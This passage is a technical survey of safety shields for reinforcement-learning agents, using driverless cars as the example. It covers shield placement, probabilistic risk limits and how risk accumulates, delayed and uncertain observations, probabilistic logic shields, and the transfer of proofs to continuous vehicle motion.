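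Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking while keeping the timing fixed. They trained agents to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five algorithm variants with ten runs each. All the safeguards used the same set of safe states, and none of the safeguarded agents violated the safety rules. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave higher rewards on average than projection or masking. Penalising rejected actions improved the results of both replacement and projection. Learning from the executed action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement, particularly for PPO.

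This ranking is weak evidence about how masks would perform for a car with a few discrete actions. The continuous-control masks in this test had to fit into centred boxes, which excluded many safe actions, and Krasowski and colleagues report that masking performs well with discrete actions. They also mention a 2021 study of adaptive cruise control by Brosowsky and colleagues, in which a masked agent converged slightly faster than one with projection.

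The finding on penalties appears to contradict the result from the larger grid world, where penalties led to longer paths. The tasks differ in many ways, so we can't be sure why. The best path in the grid may have run close to forbidden moves, so that the penalties taught the agent to avoid the whole area. An engineer should try training both with and without a penalty.

More recent experiments have mostly compared safeguarded agents with unprotected ones. Oh and colleagues trained a small simulated robot car to reach a goal between pillars and to circle quickly inside a square wall. They used soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous control, and ran each method five times. Their filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the robot could still stop safely. With the filter, the robot committed no violations in either task,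 and its final rewards were at least as high as without it. In the circling task the agent also learned considerably faster, presumably because it spent less time on drives that ended at the wall.

A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. The robot had an easier task than a car on a road, because nothing else was moving and stopping was always safe.

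Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 experiments add little evidence about placement, because all their shielded agents used masks. In one experiment, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Over five runs, the unshielded agents reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, which a reward curve alone would not have shown.

### An agent that has never seen danger

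Könighofer and colleagues mention, as an argument against shielding during training, that exploring unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task. An agent that has trained behind the stop-line shield has never been at (2,3), two cells from the line at top speed. If the car slides into that state on ice, the network has to respond to a situation unlike any in its training. Krasowski and colleagues similarly note that unprotected agents may be better informed about how the system behaves.

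The theorem by Oh and colleagues partly answers this objection. The best safe policy never visits dangerous states, so in the long run an agent loses nothing by not learning about them. But this assumes the shield is always on and its model is correct, whereas the objection is about what happens when the model fails.

In a simulator, where crashes are harmless, the engineer can train two policies. The driving policy trains with the shield it will have on the road, so that it learns to drive well within the shield's limits. The recovery policy trains without the shield, starting from dangerous states, and learns to limit the damage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a related method, in which a recovery policy takes over when the main one is likely to enter an unsafe state.

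### Choosing a placement

A preemptive shield is usually the better choice if the agent selects from a small set of actions, such as "brake", "hold" and "accelerate", and its algorithm has a masked version. The agent keeps the final decision, and the designer doesn't have to decide how to reward rejected actions. The shield must check every action at every step, but this takes hardly any time for three actions.

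For direct control of steering and throttle, a post-posed shield is more practical because it only has to check one proposed action and have one safe alternative ready. It's also the only option for a finished agent that the engineer can't retrain or inspect. The results of Brorholt and colleagues suggest that adding the shield may make such an agent perform much worse, so retraining is worth the effort when it's possible.

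An engineer who trains an agent behind a post-posed shield should keep the substitution rule fixed, include any shield memory in the agent's observations, and have the agent output a ranked list of actions if the algorithm allows it. For PPO, a sensible starting point is to train on the action the agent proposed, with a small penalty when the shield replaces it. Deep Q-learning can also learn from the executed action.

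A preemptive shield protects the car only if the agent's software always chooses from the shield's list of allowed actions. The engineer can guard against a programming error by also using the same table as a post-posed check between the agent and the car's controls. If the software follows the list, this check never changes an action, so any correction indicates a fault in the software.

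## Setting a risk limit when no action is safe against every driver

The shields described so far allow an action only if nothing the environment does afterwards can force a violation. In dense traffic there may be no such action. A car driving between two trucks can't prevent one of them from swerving into it, and standing still doesn't help, because another driver can hit a parked car. If the model allows other drivers to do these things, the winning region is empty. If the rule covers only collisions that happen while the car is moving, the region may shrink to the states in which the car stands still, and the shield then never lets it start moving.

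The engineer could assume that trucks never swerve, but that is false. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same dilemma for sensors and actuators that rarely fail. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, and one in which they can fail at any time is too pessimistic to give useful results. Cano Córdoba (2025) tested worst-case shields on simulated cars in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* and questions whether such shields can be workable at all. The alternative is to give each event a probability and limit the risk.

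### Calculating the least achievable risk

A probabilistic shield has two settings, a horizon of h steps and a limit ε. It allows an action if the probability of a violation within the horizon is at most ε, assuming the car behaves as safely as it can after taking that action.

Let x(s, h) be the least probability of a violation within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. In every other state x(s, 0) = 0, and for longer horizons

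x(s, h) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The program works upwards from h = 0, and its running time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The shield then allows action a in state s if the sum for that action is at most ε.

An absolute shield never lets the stop-line car start if its brakes can fail at every step. Now suppose that each attempt to brake fails with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, and that the car then keeps its speed for that step. The car is at (6,3), six cells from the line at top speed, and the agent wants to hold its speed. That would take the car to (3,3), from where it would brake at every step:

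- At (0,1), a single failure takes the car over the line, so the risk is 0.01.
- At (1,2), braking leads to (0,1) if it works and over the line if it fails. The risk is 0.99 · 0.01 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.0199.
- At (3,3), braking leads to (1,2) if it works. If it fails, the car reaches (0,3), where even working brakes are too late. The risk is 0.99 · 0.0199 + 0.01 · 1 ≈ 0.0297.

Holding at (6,3) therefore carries a risk of about 3%, while braking carries a risk of about 0.04% by the same calculation. A shield with ε = 0.01 allows only braking, and one with ε = 0.05 allows both. A horizon of ten steps is enough here, because by then the car has either stopped or crossed.

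The horizon usually has to be finite. An event with a tiny probability at every step is almost certain to happen in a drive that never ends, so a shield with an infinite horizon would be nearly as strict as an absolute one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

Tolerating a little risk can greatly change what the agent learns. A drone demonstration with wind used a horizon of 20 steps and risk limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. With a limit of 0, the drone flew all the way around a building. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a limit of 0.

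In some states, even the safest action has a risk above ε. The shield can then fall back on the safest action, or the engineer can use a relative limit from the start. Cano Córdoba allows an action if its chance of avoiding a violation is at least λ times the best chance available. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the safest action has a 75% chance of avoiding a violation. An absolute requirement of 60% would allow only actions with at least a 60% chance, while the relative limit allows actions down to 45%. A relative limit always allows at least one action, but it is most lenient when even the safest action is risky.

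### Risks that add up

Könighofer and colleagues show a flaw in this kind of shield with a chain of four decisions. At each one, the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which causes a violation with a probability of 0.1. The probability of a violation within the four steps must not exceed 0.1. At the first decision the shield allows B, because the agent can still choose A three times and keep the total at 0.1. At each later decision the shield repeats the calculation, gets 0.1 again and allows B. An agent that always takes B avoids a violation with a probability of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so it causes one with a probability of 0.34, more than three times the limit.

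If the drive has no end, the total risk can come arbitrarily close to 1. Cano Córdoba proves this with a risky action that leads back to the same state if it goes well. For example, a car at a blind junction might either wait safely or creep forward and back, with a 5% chance of a crash each time it creeps. A shield with a 10% limit allows the creeping every time, and a car that keeps creeping will eventually crash.

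Forbidding B altogether would work in the chain, but in general this approach can block every action even where safe policies exist. Another approach, called a permissive policy, counts past risks, so the agent may take B only if it has not taken it before. A past risk counts even if the car came through safely, because the limit applies to all drives that begin the same way, and in a tenth of them the car did not come through safely. Könighofer and colleagues consider permissive policies conservative and hard to compute. They prefer the flawed definition, which at least never blocks an action after which the agent could still meet the limit. Heck and colleagues note that finding the best permissive policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it in polynomial time.

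### Shields that keep the total within the limit

Counting past risks is not enough when a drive can branch. Heck and colleagues use a five-state example to prove that no shield can both enforce a probabilistic limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. In driving terms, a car reaches junction 1 or junction 2 with equal probability. At either one it can wait, which is safe, or go, which is certain to break the rule. If the overall limit on the probability of breaking the rule is 0.5, a policy of going at either one of the junctions and waiting at the other meets it, but going at both breaks the rule every time.

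Suppose the car is at junction 1 and the agent selects "go". The shield has no information about what the agent would do at junction 2. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with a safe policy, but allowing the agent to go at both junctions brings the total to 1.

Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every branch it didn't take. This fixes the problem in the chain, where the shield records the 0.1 from the first B and blocks the second, but at the junctions it still lets the agent go both times. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches. It provably stays within the limit, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than an absolute shield.

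A saturated shield fixes the choice in advance, for instance by allowing "go" at junction 1 and never at junction 2. It keeps the risk within the limit, and allowing any further policy would break that limit. Such a shield exists for every finite MDP, but no algorithm computes it directly. Heck and colleagues approximate it using a log of earlier drives. Their program starts with only the safest actions, then goes through the recorded choices and adds each one if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. The order matters, because a useless choice added early can use up the risk allowance that a useful one needs later. The program can also extend the shield while the agent is in use, but only between drives, because Heck and colleagues prove that an update during a drive can break the limit.

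In one test, an agent had to serve as many requests as possible before a battery ran out. Without a shield, it had a 48% probability of reaching a forbidden state. With the risk limit set at 1%, a shield that judged each step separately allowed every choice, while a shield built from a log kept to the limit and still allowed 79% of the agent's choices. In the larger of two drone tasks, with a limit of 20%, the shield built from a log reduced the risk from 91% to 20% and allowed 74% of choices, compared with 16% for an absolute shield.

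The guarantee assumes that the engineer knows every transition probability exactly. Most of the shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps. They used up to 432 megabytes of memory, while the simpler shields needed a few megabytes. For a car, the larger difficulty is probably that the log stores complete histories. Two drives through traffic are hardly ever the same, so the shield would mostly fall back on the safest actions. Heck and colleagues also tried shields that ignore the history. These sometimes did better but were much stricter in many cases.

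Hamel-De le Court and colleagues track the remaining risk as a budget, which starts at the overall limit. Before each action, the agent must assign a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the worst probabilities within the estimated ranges to allow for uncertainty, must not exceed the current budget. A state in which the rule is broken always requires a budget of 1.

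In the chain with a limit of 0.2, taking B uses 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 and leaves 0.1 for the 90% of cases that go well, so the budget in those cases is 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.111. Taking B again reduces the budget to 0.011 / 0.9 ≈ 0.012. This is too little to take B a third time with certainty, but the agent may take it with a probability of about 12%, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.2.

This also avoids the problem of the two junctions. An agent with a budget of 0.5 has to divide it before observing which junction it will reach. Assigning 1 to junction 1 leaves 0 for junction 2, so the shield receives information about the branch that the car does not take. The drawback is that the learning algorithm has to choose budgets as well as actions.

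They prove that the shield always leaves the agent a way to continue and that every policy it allows keeps the total risk within the limit. These guarantees require a finite model, a safety specification in LTL, true probabilities that lie within the estimated ranges, and a starting state whose least achievable risk is within the limit. They also prove that an agent behind the shield can earn as much reward as the best safe policy, apart from a loss that shrinks as the calculated risks become more exact.

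The second result, about rewards, needs the further assumption that the sequence of labels and actions determines exactly which real states the system has passed through. In driving, labels and actions rarely do this, because many positions share the same rounded distance. The safety guarantee could still hold, but the result about rewards would not apply.

To learn the ranges, the engineer must either know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for any that do, because observations alone cannot rule out a transition. In a variant of the game Pacman, small samples gave ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The experiments measured safety over only 15 episodes at a time, too few to check a limit of a few percent, so the guarantee depends on the proof.

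A single limit on "a violation" also treats all situations alike. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli shield agents under nested requirements. One requirement in their experiments was that, with at least 90% probability, the agent never enters a state from which its chance of staying safe forever is below 60%. They interpret these as states where one might want a human to take over. A requirement of this form could limit how often a driverless car calls for help, though a car would need much stricter thresholds.

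They prove that the agent meets the requirement throughout training and that the best policy behind the shield is as good as the best safe policy. The proofs assume a known MDP and a restricted logic, which allows "and" but not a general "or" between requirements. The optimality result also needs the complete set of achievable probabilities for every state, and the agent has to track one probability for each nested part of the formula. The largest test, another version of Pacman, had more than 100,000 states. None of these 2026 papers tested a driving agent.

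### Calculating the risk during the drive

All these calculations cover states that the car may never visit. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) instead calculate the risk only for the next decision, while the agent is travelling towards it. Their example is a two-player version of the computer game Snake. When the agent's snake enters a corridor, a program builds a small MDP of everything that could happen up to the next crossing and for a set number of steps beyond it, including every route the other snake might take. It finds the lowest achievable risk for each exit. If the other snake commits to a route early, the program can recalculate with less uncertainty.

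For horizons of up to 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was under a second, but the slowest calculation took about three seconds. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds. By comparison, an earlier group needed about six hours to compute a complete shield with a horizon of 10 for a similar game.

Online shielding has no upper bound on its computing time, so it can't guarantee an answer in time and suits only agents that can wait for the calculation to finish. It also covers only a finite horizon, beyond which every option may be dangerous. The MDPs become too large if almost every state requires a decision. A car travelling at 15 metres per second has to decide constantly and cannot pause, so online shielding seems better suited to choices such as which lane to take at the next junction, with a simpler shield controlling the brakes.

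The same experiments add to the case for leaving a shield on after training. In the riskier of two deep-learning setups, an agent trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 unshielded games, while an agent trained with a shield won 698. With a shield on, they won 913 and 906. Penalties for blocked actions during training narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

### A car among pedestrians

Cano Córdoba tested a probabilistic shield on a simulated car that parks itself while pedestrians walk around the parking lot. A reinforcement-learned agent controls the pedals and steering, and the shield can override only the pedals. The program loads a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian, which models the car and that one person, and the car may take only actions that all of these shields allow. In theory the shields could contradict each other, for example if one person were in front of the car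 and another behind. This did not happen in the experiments, because braking hard is almost always safe at parking speed.

The probabilities for the car come from a detailed simulation of an existing vehicle. Cano Córdoba ran it 100 times for each combination of a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second and one of seven pedal positions, and counted how often each change of speed occurred. The shield's model rounds positions to 2 metres and speeds to 2 metres per second.

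The pedestrian model has a much weaker basis, because its figures are assumptions. At every step, a pedestrian's speed along each of two axes comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 metres per second for adults, 1 for elderly people and 3 for children. An adult therefore moves at about 2.5 metres per second on average, which is a jogging pace, and can reverse direction from one step to the next. Cano Córdoba names this lack of inertia as a limitation.

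The comparison was with an automatic emergency brake, which reacts to the expected time until a collision. The table shows averages over 20 arrangements of pedestrians, each simulated for 20 seconds:

| Measure | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the pedestrian (m) | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.07 |
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
| Use of the brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
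| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Distance to the goal (m) | 13.2 | 14.2 | 12.8 |

With the shield alone, the car kept about the same distance from pedestrians and drove more smoothly. Combining the shield with the emergency brake led to the most braking and the least progress towards the goal, so using both may be too cautious. These differences are uncertain because jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as roughness) varied a lot for 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.80 with the emergency brake and 0.65 with the shield. The thesis gives no collision counts and doesn't state the risk limit or the horizon, so the results are evidence about comfort more than about safety. In dense traffic, the shield would also need a model of drivers, who follow lanes and react to the ego car.

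### Choosing the limit for road traffic

In all of these studies, the researchers chose ε themselves. That is reasonable for a drone in a grid, but on a road the limit determines how much danger a manufacturer may impose on people who never agreed to it. A public authority would be better suited to set it, and would probably express it as violations per hour or per kilometre. Engineers would then have to convert that rate into a limit for each decision.

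A small risk limit per decision can allow a much larger risk over a whole drive. Suppose ε is one in a million, the shield judges each step afresh, and the car makes one decision per second. An agent that used the full limit every time could reach a total risk of about 3,600 in a million, or 0.36%, in an hour. For 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, that would be up to 36 violations a day. Most decisions carry far less risk than the limit, so the real figure should be lower, but the shield does not guarantee that. The estimate also assumes that no danger lies just beyond the shield's horizon.

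A shield that limits the total risk over each ten-second stretch gives a tighter hourly bound, because an hour has only 360 such stretches. With the same ε, the bound is 0.036% per hour, or about four violations a day for the 10,000 cars. A limit for the whole trip would need no conversion, but the agent could use up most of it in the first minute and then have to drive with extreme caution, or stop.

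A single risk limit is also not enough. Crossing a stop line at walking pace and hitting a pedestrian are both violations, but nobody would accept them equally often. Each rule needs its own limit, and all the limits have to hold at the same time. *SC2* can express this kind of combined requirement.

Small risk limits are hard to support with data. To allow at most one violation in a million hours, a shield that judges one decision per second would need an ε of about 3 in 10 billion. Confirming with 95% confidence, from observation alone, that one action in one state is that safe takes more than 10 billion trials without a violation. No fleet can collect that many trials for every state, so figures this small would have to come mostly from assumptions about how drivers behave and how brakes fail.

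## Allowing for late and uncertain observations

The shields described so far receive the correct label at the moment they need it. On a real car, sensors take time to produce a reading, software takes more time to find the objects in it, and the result may be wrong. If the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, a reading that is one second old can overstate the distance to the stop line by 15 metres.

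Labels that arrive one step late are enough to make the stop-line shield fail. Suppose the car was at (6,3), six cells from the line at top speed, and has since held its speed. It is now at (3,3), where it has to brake. The shield still reads (6,3), so it uses the entry for that state and lets the car hold its speed again. The car moves to (0,3), where it can no longer stop.

### Acting on an old observation

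The remedy is easy here because the stop-line car always moves as the model predicts. If the shield stores the fact that the car held its speed after (6,3), it can compute that the car is now at (3,3). If the environment can behave in more than one way, though, several current states may fit the last observation and the car's actions since then. The shield must then allow only actions that are safe in all of those states.

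When observations arrive late, the shield may forbid an action that is safe in the car's actual state. Suppose the stop-line car, whose brakes can fail once, was last observed at (8,3) with no failure so far, and has since tried to brake. If the brakes worked, the car is at (6,2) and could safely hold its speed. If they failed, it is at (5,3) and has to brake. The shield has to allow for both states, so it permits only braking.

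Sometimes no single action is safe in every possible state. Suppose a pedestrian on a traffic island steps off to the left or the right. The car can pass safely on the other side, but an old reading doesn't show which side that is. The shield has to slow the car down before this situation arises, so the program must solve the game again with the delay included.

Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, do this with an algorithm that Chen and colleagues had developed for games with delay. The engineer sets a worst-case delay of δ steps, and the shield remembers the last δ actions. The program first solves the game without delay, then with a delay of one step, and so on up to δ. For a delay of d steps, a last observed state s and the actions a₁ to a_d since then, the allowed actions are

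λ(d, s, a₁ … a_d) = ⋂ λ(d − 1, s′, a₂ … a_d)

The symbol ⋂ means that an action must be in the set for every state s′ that can follow s after action a₁. If no action is left, the program also forbids the earlier choices that lead to this situation.

With three possible actions and a delay of three steps, each state has 3³ = 27 action sequences to consider. The program saves work by dropping states as it goes, because if the car cannot stay safe from a state with a short delay, it cannot do so with a longer one.

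A shield can store fewer past actions than there are steps of delay, but it then needs a larger margin. Cano Córdoba proves that if the shield stores only μ of the last δ actions, the car must always stay at least δ − μ + 1 steps away from the dangerous states.

### Choosing among safe corrections

Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two ways to score states when a post-posed shield chooses a substitute action. A state's controllability is the longest delay, up to a cut-off, under which the car can still stay safe from that state. Its robustness is the fewest steps in which the car could reach an unsafe state. Because the current state is unknown, the shield averages the score for each action over all the states the car may be in, then picks the action with the highest average.

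The two scores can disagree. In a small grid in Cano Córdoba's thesis, a robot last observed beside a forbidden field can safely move up or left, but controllability favours left and robustness favours up. The thesis proves that the gap between the scores can be arbitrarily large. The stop-line car without brake failures is an extreme case. At (3,3), a single wrong action makes a violation unavoidable, but the car can stay safe with any delay because its movements are completely predictable.

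The choice between robustness and controllability made little difference in practice. In a larger grid, a robot collected treasures while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. Averaged over 100 games of 2,000 steps, the robot collected 42.5 treasures without delay and 26.8 with a three-step delay when the shield used robustness, compared with 41.3 and 27.5 when it used controllability. Robustness takes less computation. A preemptive shield gave the highest averages, 50.1 without delay and 30.2 with it, but intervened more often.

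### Another car and pedestrians in CARLA

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The driver was CARLA's standard autopilot, which they had made more reckless, rather than a learned agent.

In the first scenario, the ego car and another car approach an intersection without traffic lights or signs. The model records each car's distance from the crossing, from 0 to 100 metres in steps of 2 metres, and its speed, from 0 to 20 metres per second in steps of 1. With 51 distances and 21 speeds for each car, the model has 51² × 21² = 1,147,041 states. In each half-second time step, each car can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², or coast. The other car may choose any of these actions, so after a delay of 1.5 seconds it can be up to 2.25 metres ahead of or behind where it would be at constant speed.

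The model deliberately overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking. It defines collisions more crudely, counting two cars as colliding when they are the same distance from the crossing, even if both are still 50 metres away, and ignoring their length.

The second scenario has pedestrians at a crosswalk, who can move 1 metre in any direction per time step. A state is unsafe if the car is travelling faster than 2 metres per second, is less than 5 metres from a pedestrian, and is further from the crosswalk than the pedestrian is. The times needed to compute the shields were:

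| Scenario | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay | 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other car | 1.5 s | 13 s | 48 s | 167 s |
| Pedestrians | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |

After the first step of delay, each further step multiplied the time needed to compute the shield by about 3.5 to 4. This is roughly the growth one would expect, since the number of action sequences triples with each step. Three minutes is acceptable because the engineer computes the shield in advance, but a delay of ten steps would take too long.

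At the intersection, the shield without delay braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, the shields intervened earlier and for longer, and often switched on and off during the same approach, because they guarded against manoeuvres the other car then did not make. No collisions occurred at any of the starting positions and speeds tested, though the paper does not give the number tested.

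With pedestrians, the shields also started braking earlier as the delay grew, and the car never broke the safety rule. However, rounding errors in the model occasionally took the car into states where the shield allowed no action. Cano Córdoba expects a finer grid to make this rare and notes that the shield's behaviour is undefined when reality differs from the model. This could happen with pedestrians, because the model limits them to 2 metres per second, a brisk walk, and a child running after a ball is faster.

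### Keeping track of every possible state

A reading can also arrive on time but leave the state uncertain. Suppose the stop-line car measures its speed exactly but its distance only as "far" (5 to 10 cells) or "near" (0 to 4 cells). If it reads speed 3 and "far", it could be in any of six states. One of them, (5,3), requires braking, so the shield allows only braking. After braking, the car is 3 to 8 cells from the line at speed 2. If the sensor still reads "far", the shield can rule out distances of 3 and 4 cells.

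The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. The shield keeps a set B of all states the car could be in. After an action a and an observation z, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : s′ can follow some state in B after a, and z is possible in s′}

This update requires knowing which movements and readings are possible, but not how likely they are. The program then solves a game whose positions are these sets, which is difficult because there are so many of them. The 44 states of the stop-line model have 2⁴⁴ − 1 non-empty subsets, or about 17.6 trillion. Most of them never occur, but the number still grows exponentially with the size of the model.

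In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combined such shields with deep reinforcement learning. The shields kept the agents safe and could also speed up learning. The agents remained safe after an initial phase with the shield, so an overly cautious shield could be switched off later.

To handle larger models, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* splits the computation. A map, for example, becomes four quadrants, each with its own shield. Each quadrant's model also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can block an exit into danger. The agent may take only actions that all the shields allow. The paper proves that the agent then never enters a forbidden state, provided that the parts together cover every state and include every possible starting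 state. These are some of the computing times:

| Task | States in the whole model | One shield | Split computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Rover with limited fuel | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Escaping a faster robot | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercepting a robot | 49,235 | over 100,000 s | 4,601 s |

The paper puts the gain in manageable size at two orders of magnitude. The sizes it lists show less, since the largest model solved in one piece had 10,368 states and the largest one solved in parts had 49,235. (For one still larger task, it gives no overall size.)

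Agents with either type of shield had no violations, while agents without one averaged 3,153 during training and 1,023 afterwards. All the tasks were grid worlds. Like the separate shields for each pedestrian in the parking lot, the shields for different quadrants could contradict each other and leave no allowed action. If the real system can make a move that is missing from the model, the true state may drop out of the set undetected.

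### Perception that reports probabilities

A neural network that detects obstacles in camera images usually gives a probability, such as 80% for an obstacle ahead. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* turns the network's output into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, then computes the allowed actions from that set. The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so errors can add up over many decisions, as they do with a risk limit for each step.

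*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares this method with shields that use a single best estimate of the state. The test simulates an aircraft taxiing for 20 steps, using sets with confidence levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. If errors in different steps were independent, sets with 99% confidence would miss the true state at least once in about 18% of such runs (1 − 0.99²⁰). After a miss, the shield is working with the wrong states, though this need not lead to a violation.

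Probabilistic logic shields use the probabilities directly. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, feed them into a short list of rules and calculate how likely each action is to be safe. The shield then adjusts the agent's policy π:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

Here P(safe | s) is the average safety of the agent's original choices. Actions safer than this average become more likely, and the others less likely.

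AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), an explanation by the first author, works through a driving example. The network reports an obstacle ahead with a probability of 80%, on the left with 20% and on the right with 50%. According to the rules, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with a probability of 90%, and turning towards one with 40%. Accelerating is therefore safe with a probability of 1 − 0.8 · 0.9 = 28%. The full calculation gives:

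| Action | Agent's choice | Probability of being safe | Choice with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 100% | 17% |
| Accelerate | 50% | 28% | 24% |
| Brake | 10% | 100% | 17% |
| Turn left | 10% | 92% | 16% |
| Turn right | 20% | 80% | 27% |

The shield raises average safety from 59% to 76%. The car still accelerates about a quarter of the time, even though accelerating leads to a crash in 72% of cases. A shield with a risk limit of 5% would have allowed the car only to brake or do nothing.

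Probabilistic logic shields therefore give a weaker safety guarantee. Yang and colleagues prove that the adjusted policy is at least as safe as the original in every state. This sets no upper limit on the risk, because a very dangerous policy can become safer and still be dangerous. The comparison also depends on the probabilities from the network and the rules, and normally covers only the next step.

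For their driving test, they used a car-racing game in which the car should stay off the grass. Networks with an accuracy above 99% reported whether there was grass in front of the car, to its left or to its right. The comparison was with an agent without a shield and one with a yes/no shield that rounded each probability to 0 or 1. The table shows violations during training on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over five runs:

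| Track | No shield | Yes/no shield | Probabilistic logic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Curvier | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The yes/no shield performed badly even with perfect sensors (0.84 and 0.67), so rounding was not the main problem. Yang and colleagues explain that the grass sensors don't capture the car's inertia, so a car can be heading for the grass too fast to turn away before any rule applies. A shield computed from a game would include speed and braking in its model, so this result does not count against such shields.

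The probabilistic shield's advantage seems to come largely from training. Its learning algorithm combines a shielded policy update with a penalty for choosing actions that are likely to be unsafe. With perfect sensors, the penalty alone gave violations of 0.14 and 0.20, about as low as the two together (0.21 and 0.17). The shielded update alone gave 0.58 and 0.32.

Looking further ahead reduces violations but quickly becomes too slow. In a version of Pacman, extending the calculation from one step to three lowered violations from 0.82 to 0.57 but raised the time per evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. A four-step calculation took 27 seconds.

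*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* avoids this calculation by learning how likely a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next intersection, is to stay safe. One of its test maps imitates inertia by making the agent repeat its previous action 30% of the time. On this map, the method had 98% fewer violations than a one-step probabilistic logic shield when it learned these estimates before training, and 75% fewer when it learned them during training. The experiments assumed perfect sensors and correct rules, so they do not show how well the method works with faulty perception.

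### Pedestrians who are never reported

If the perception system stops detecting a pedestrian for a few frames, the effect is similar to a delay. The shield can start from the pedestrian's last observed position and allow for every place they could have reached since, as long as the gap is no longer than the delay the shield was built for.

No shield can protect a pedestrian whom the perception system never reports, even if the shield works as designed. A delay-resilient shield has no sighting to start from. A shield that tracks sets of states has ruled out every state with a person in the road. A probabilistic logic shield that receives a probability of 0 for an obstacle ahead calculates that accelerating is perfectly safe.

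The engineer could build the model so that any apparently empty spot may contain a person. Under the crosswalk rule used in CARLA, the car could then hardly ever exceed 2 metres per second, or about 7 km/h. Limiting this assumption to places the sensors cannot see, such as the gap behind a parked van, is more practical. That covers hidden pedestrians but not those in full view whom the network fails to recognise. Only better perception, or a second sensor that fails in different situations, can reduce that risk.

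## Checking the proof against continuous vehicle motion

The proofs so far concern a car that jumps from cell to cell once per second. A real car can be anywhere inside a cell at the start of each second, and it passes through every point along its path. The proof also holds for the real car if the model meets one condition, but the stop-line model does not meet it.

### The condition for transfer

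The model has to be a sound abstraction of the real car. For every action the shield allows in a cell, the model must include a transition to each cell the car could reach in one step from any point in the original cell. The program then accounts for every move the car can make under the shield when it solves the game, so the car stays inside the winning region. A single missing transition can invalidate the proof.

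The car must also obey the rules between readings. For the stop line, obeying the rule at each reading is enough because the car only moves forwards. If it is in front of the line at two readings one second apart, it was in front of the line throughout that second. Other rules need more care, as Gu's simulated left turn showed.

*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) suggests making the rule stricter as one remedy. Suppose the car must stay off a closed patch of road. At 15 metres per second, with one reading per second, it covers 15 metres between readings, so every point of its path lies within 7.5 metres of its position at one of the two readings. If the shield keeps the car more than 7.5 metres from the patch at every reading, the car never touches it. Alternatively, the model can record a violation permanently, for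 example with a state "crashed" that the car cannot leave, so the next reading will show it.

Control theorists have defined precisely when a strategy transfers from a finite model to the real system. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) treats systems with disturbances, which for a car would include wind. It relates the model to the real system by "alternating approximate bisimulation", which ensures that a strategy that works on the model also works on the real system, whatever the disturbances. Its results cover only stable systems, in which two runs with the same inputs converge over time. Cars don't meet this condition, because two cars driving 5 metres apart at the same speed stay 5 metres apart. *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (2010) removed this requirement.

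A one-directional version, alternating simulation, is enough to transfer a controller from the model to the car. Every action in the model must have a matching real action. Wherever that real action takes the car, at least one of the cells describing its new position must be a possible next cell in the model.

This definition lets the real action depend on the car's exact position. For example, the model's action "stop at the end of the next cell" might require hard braking from one end of the current cell and gentle braking from the other. A shield that receives only the cell as input cannot choose correctly between them. Reissig and colleagues add that a controller built under this definition may have to include the whole abstraction, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

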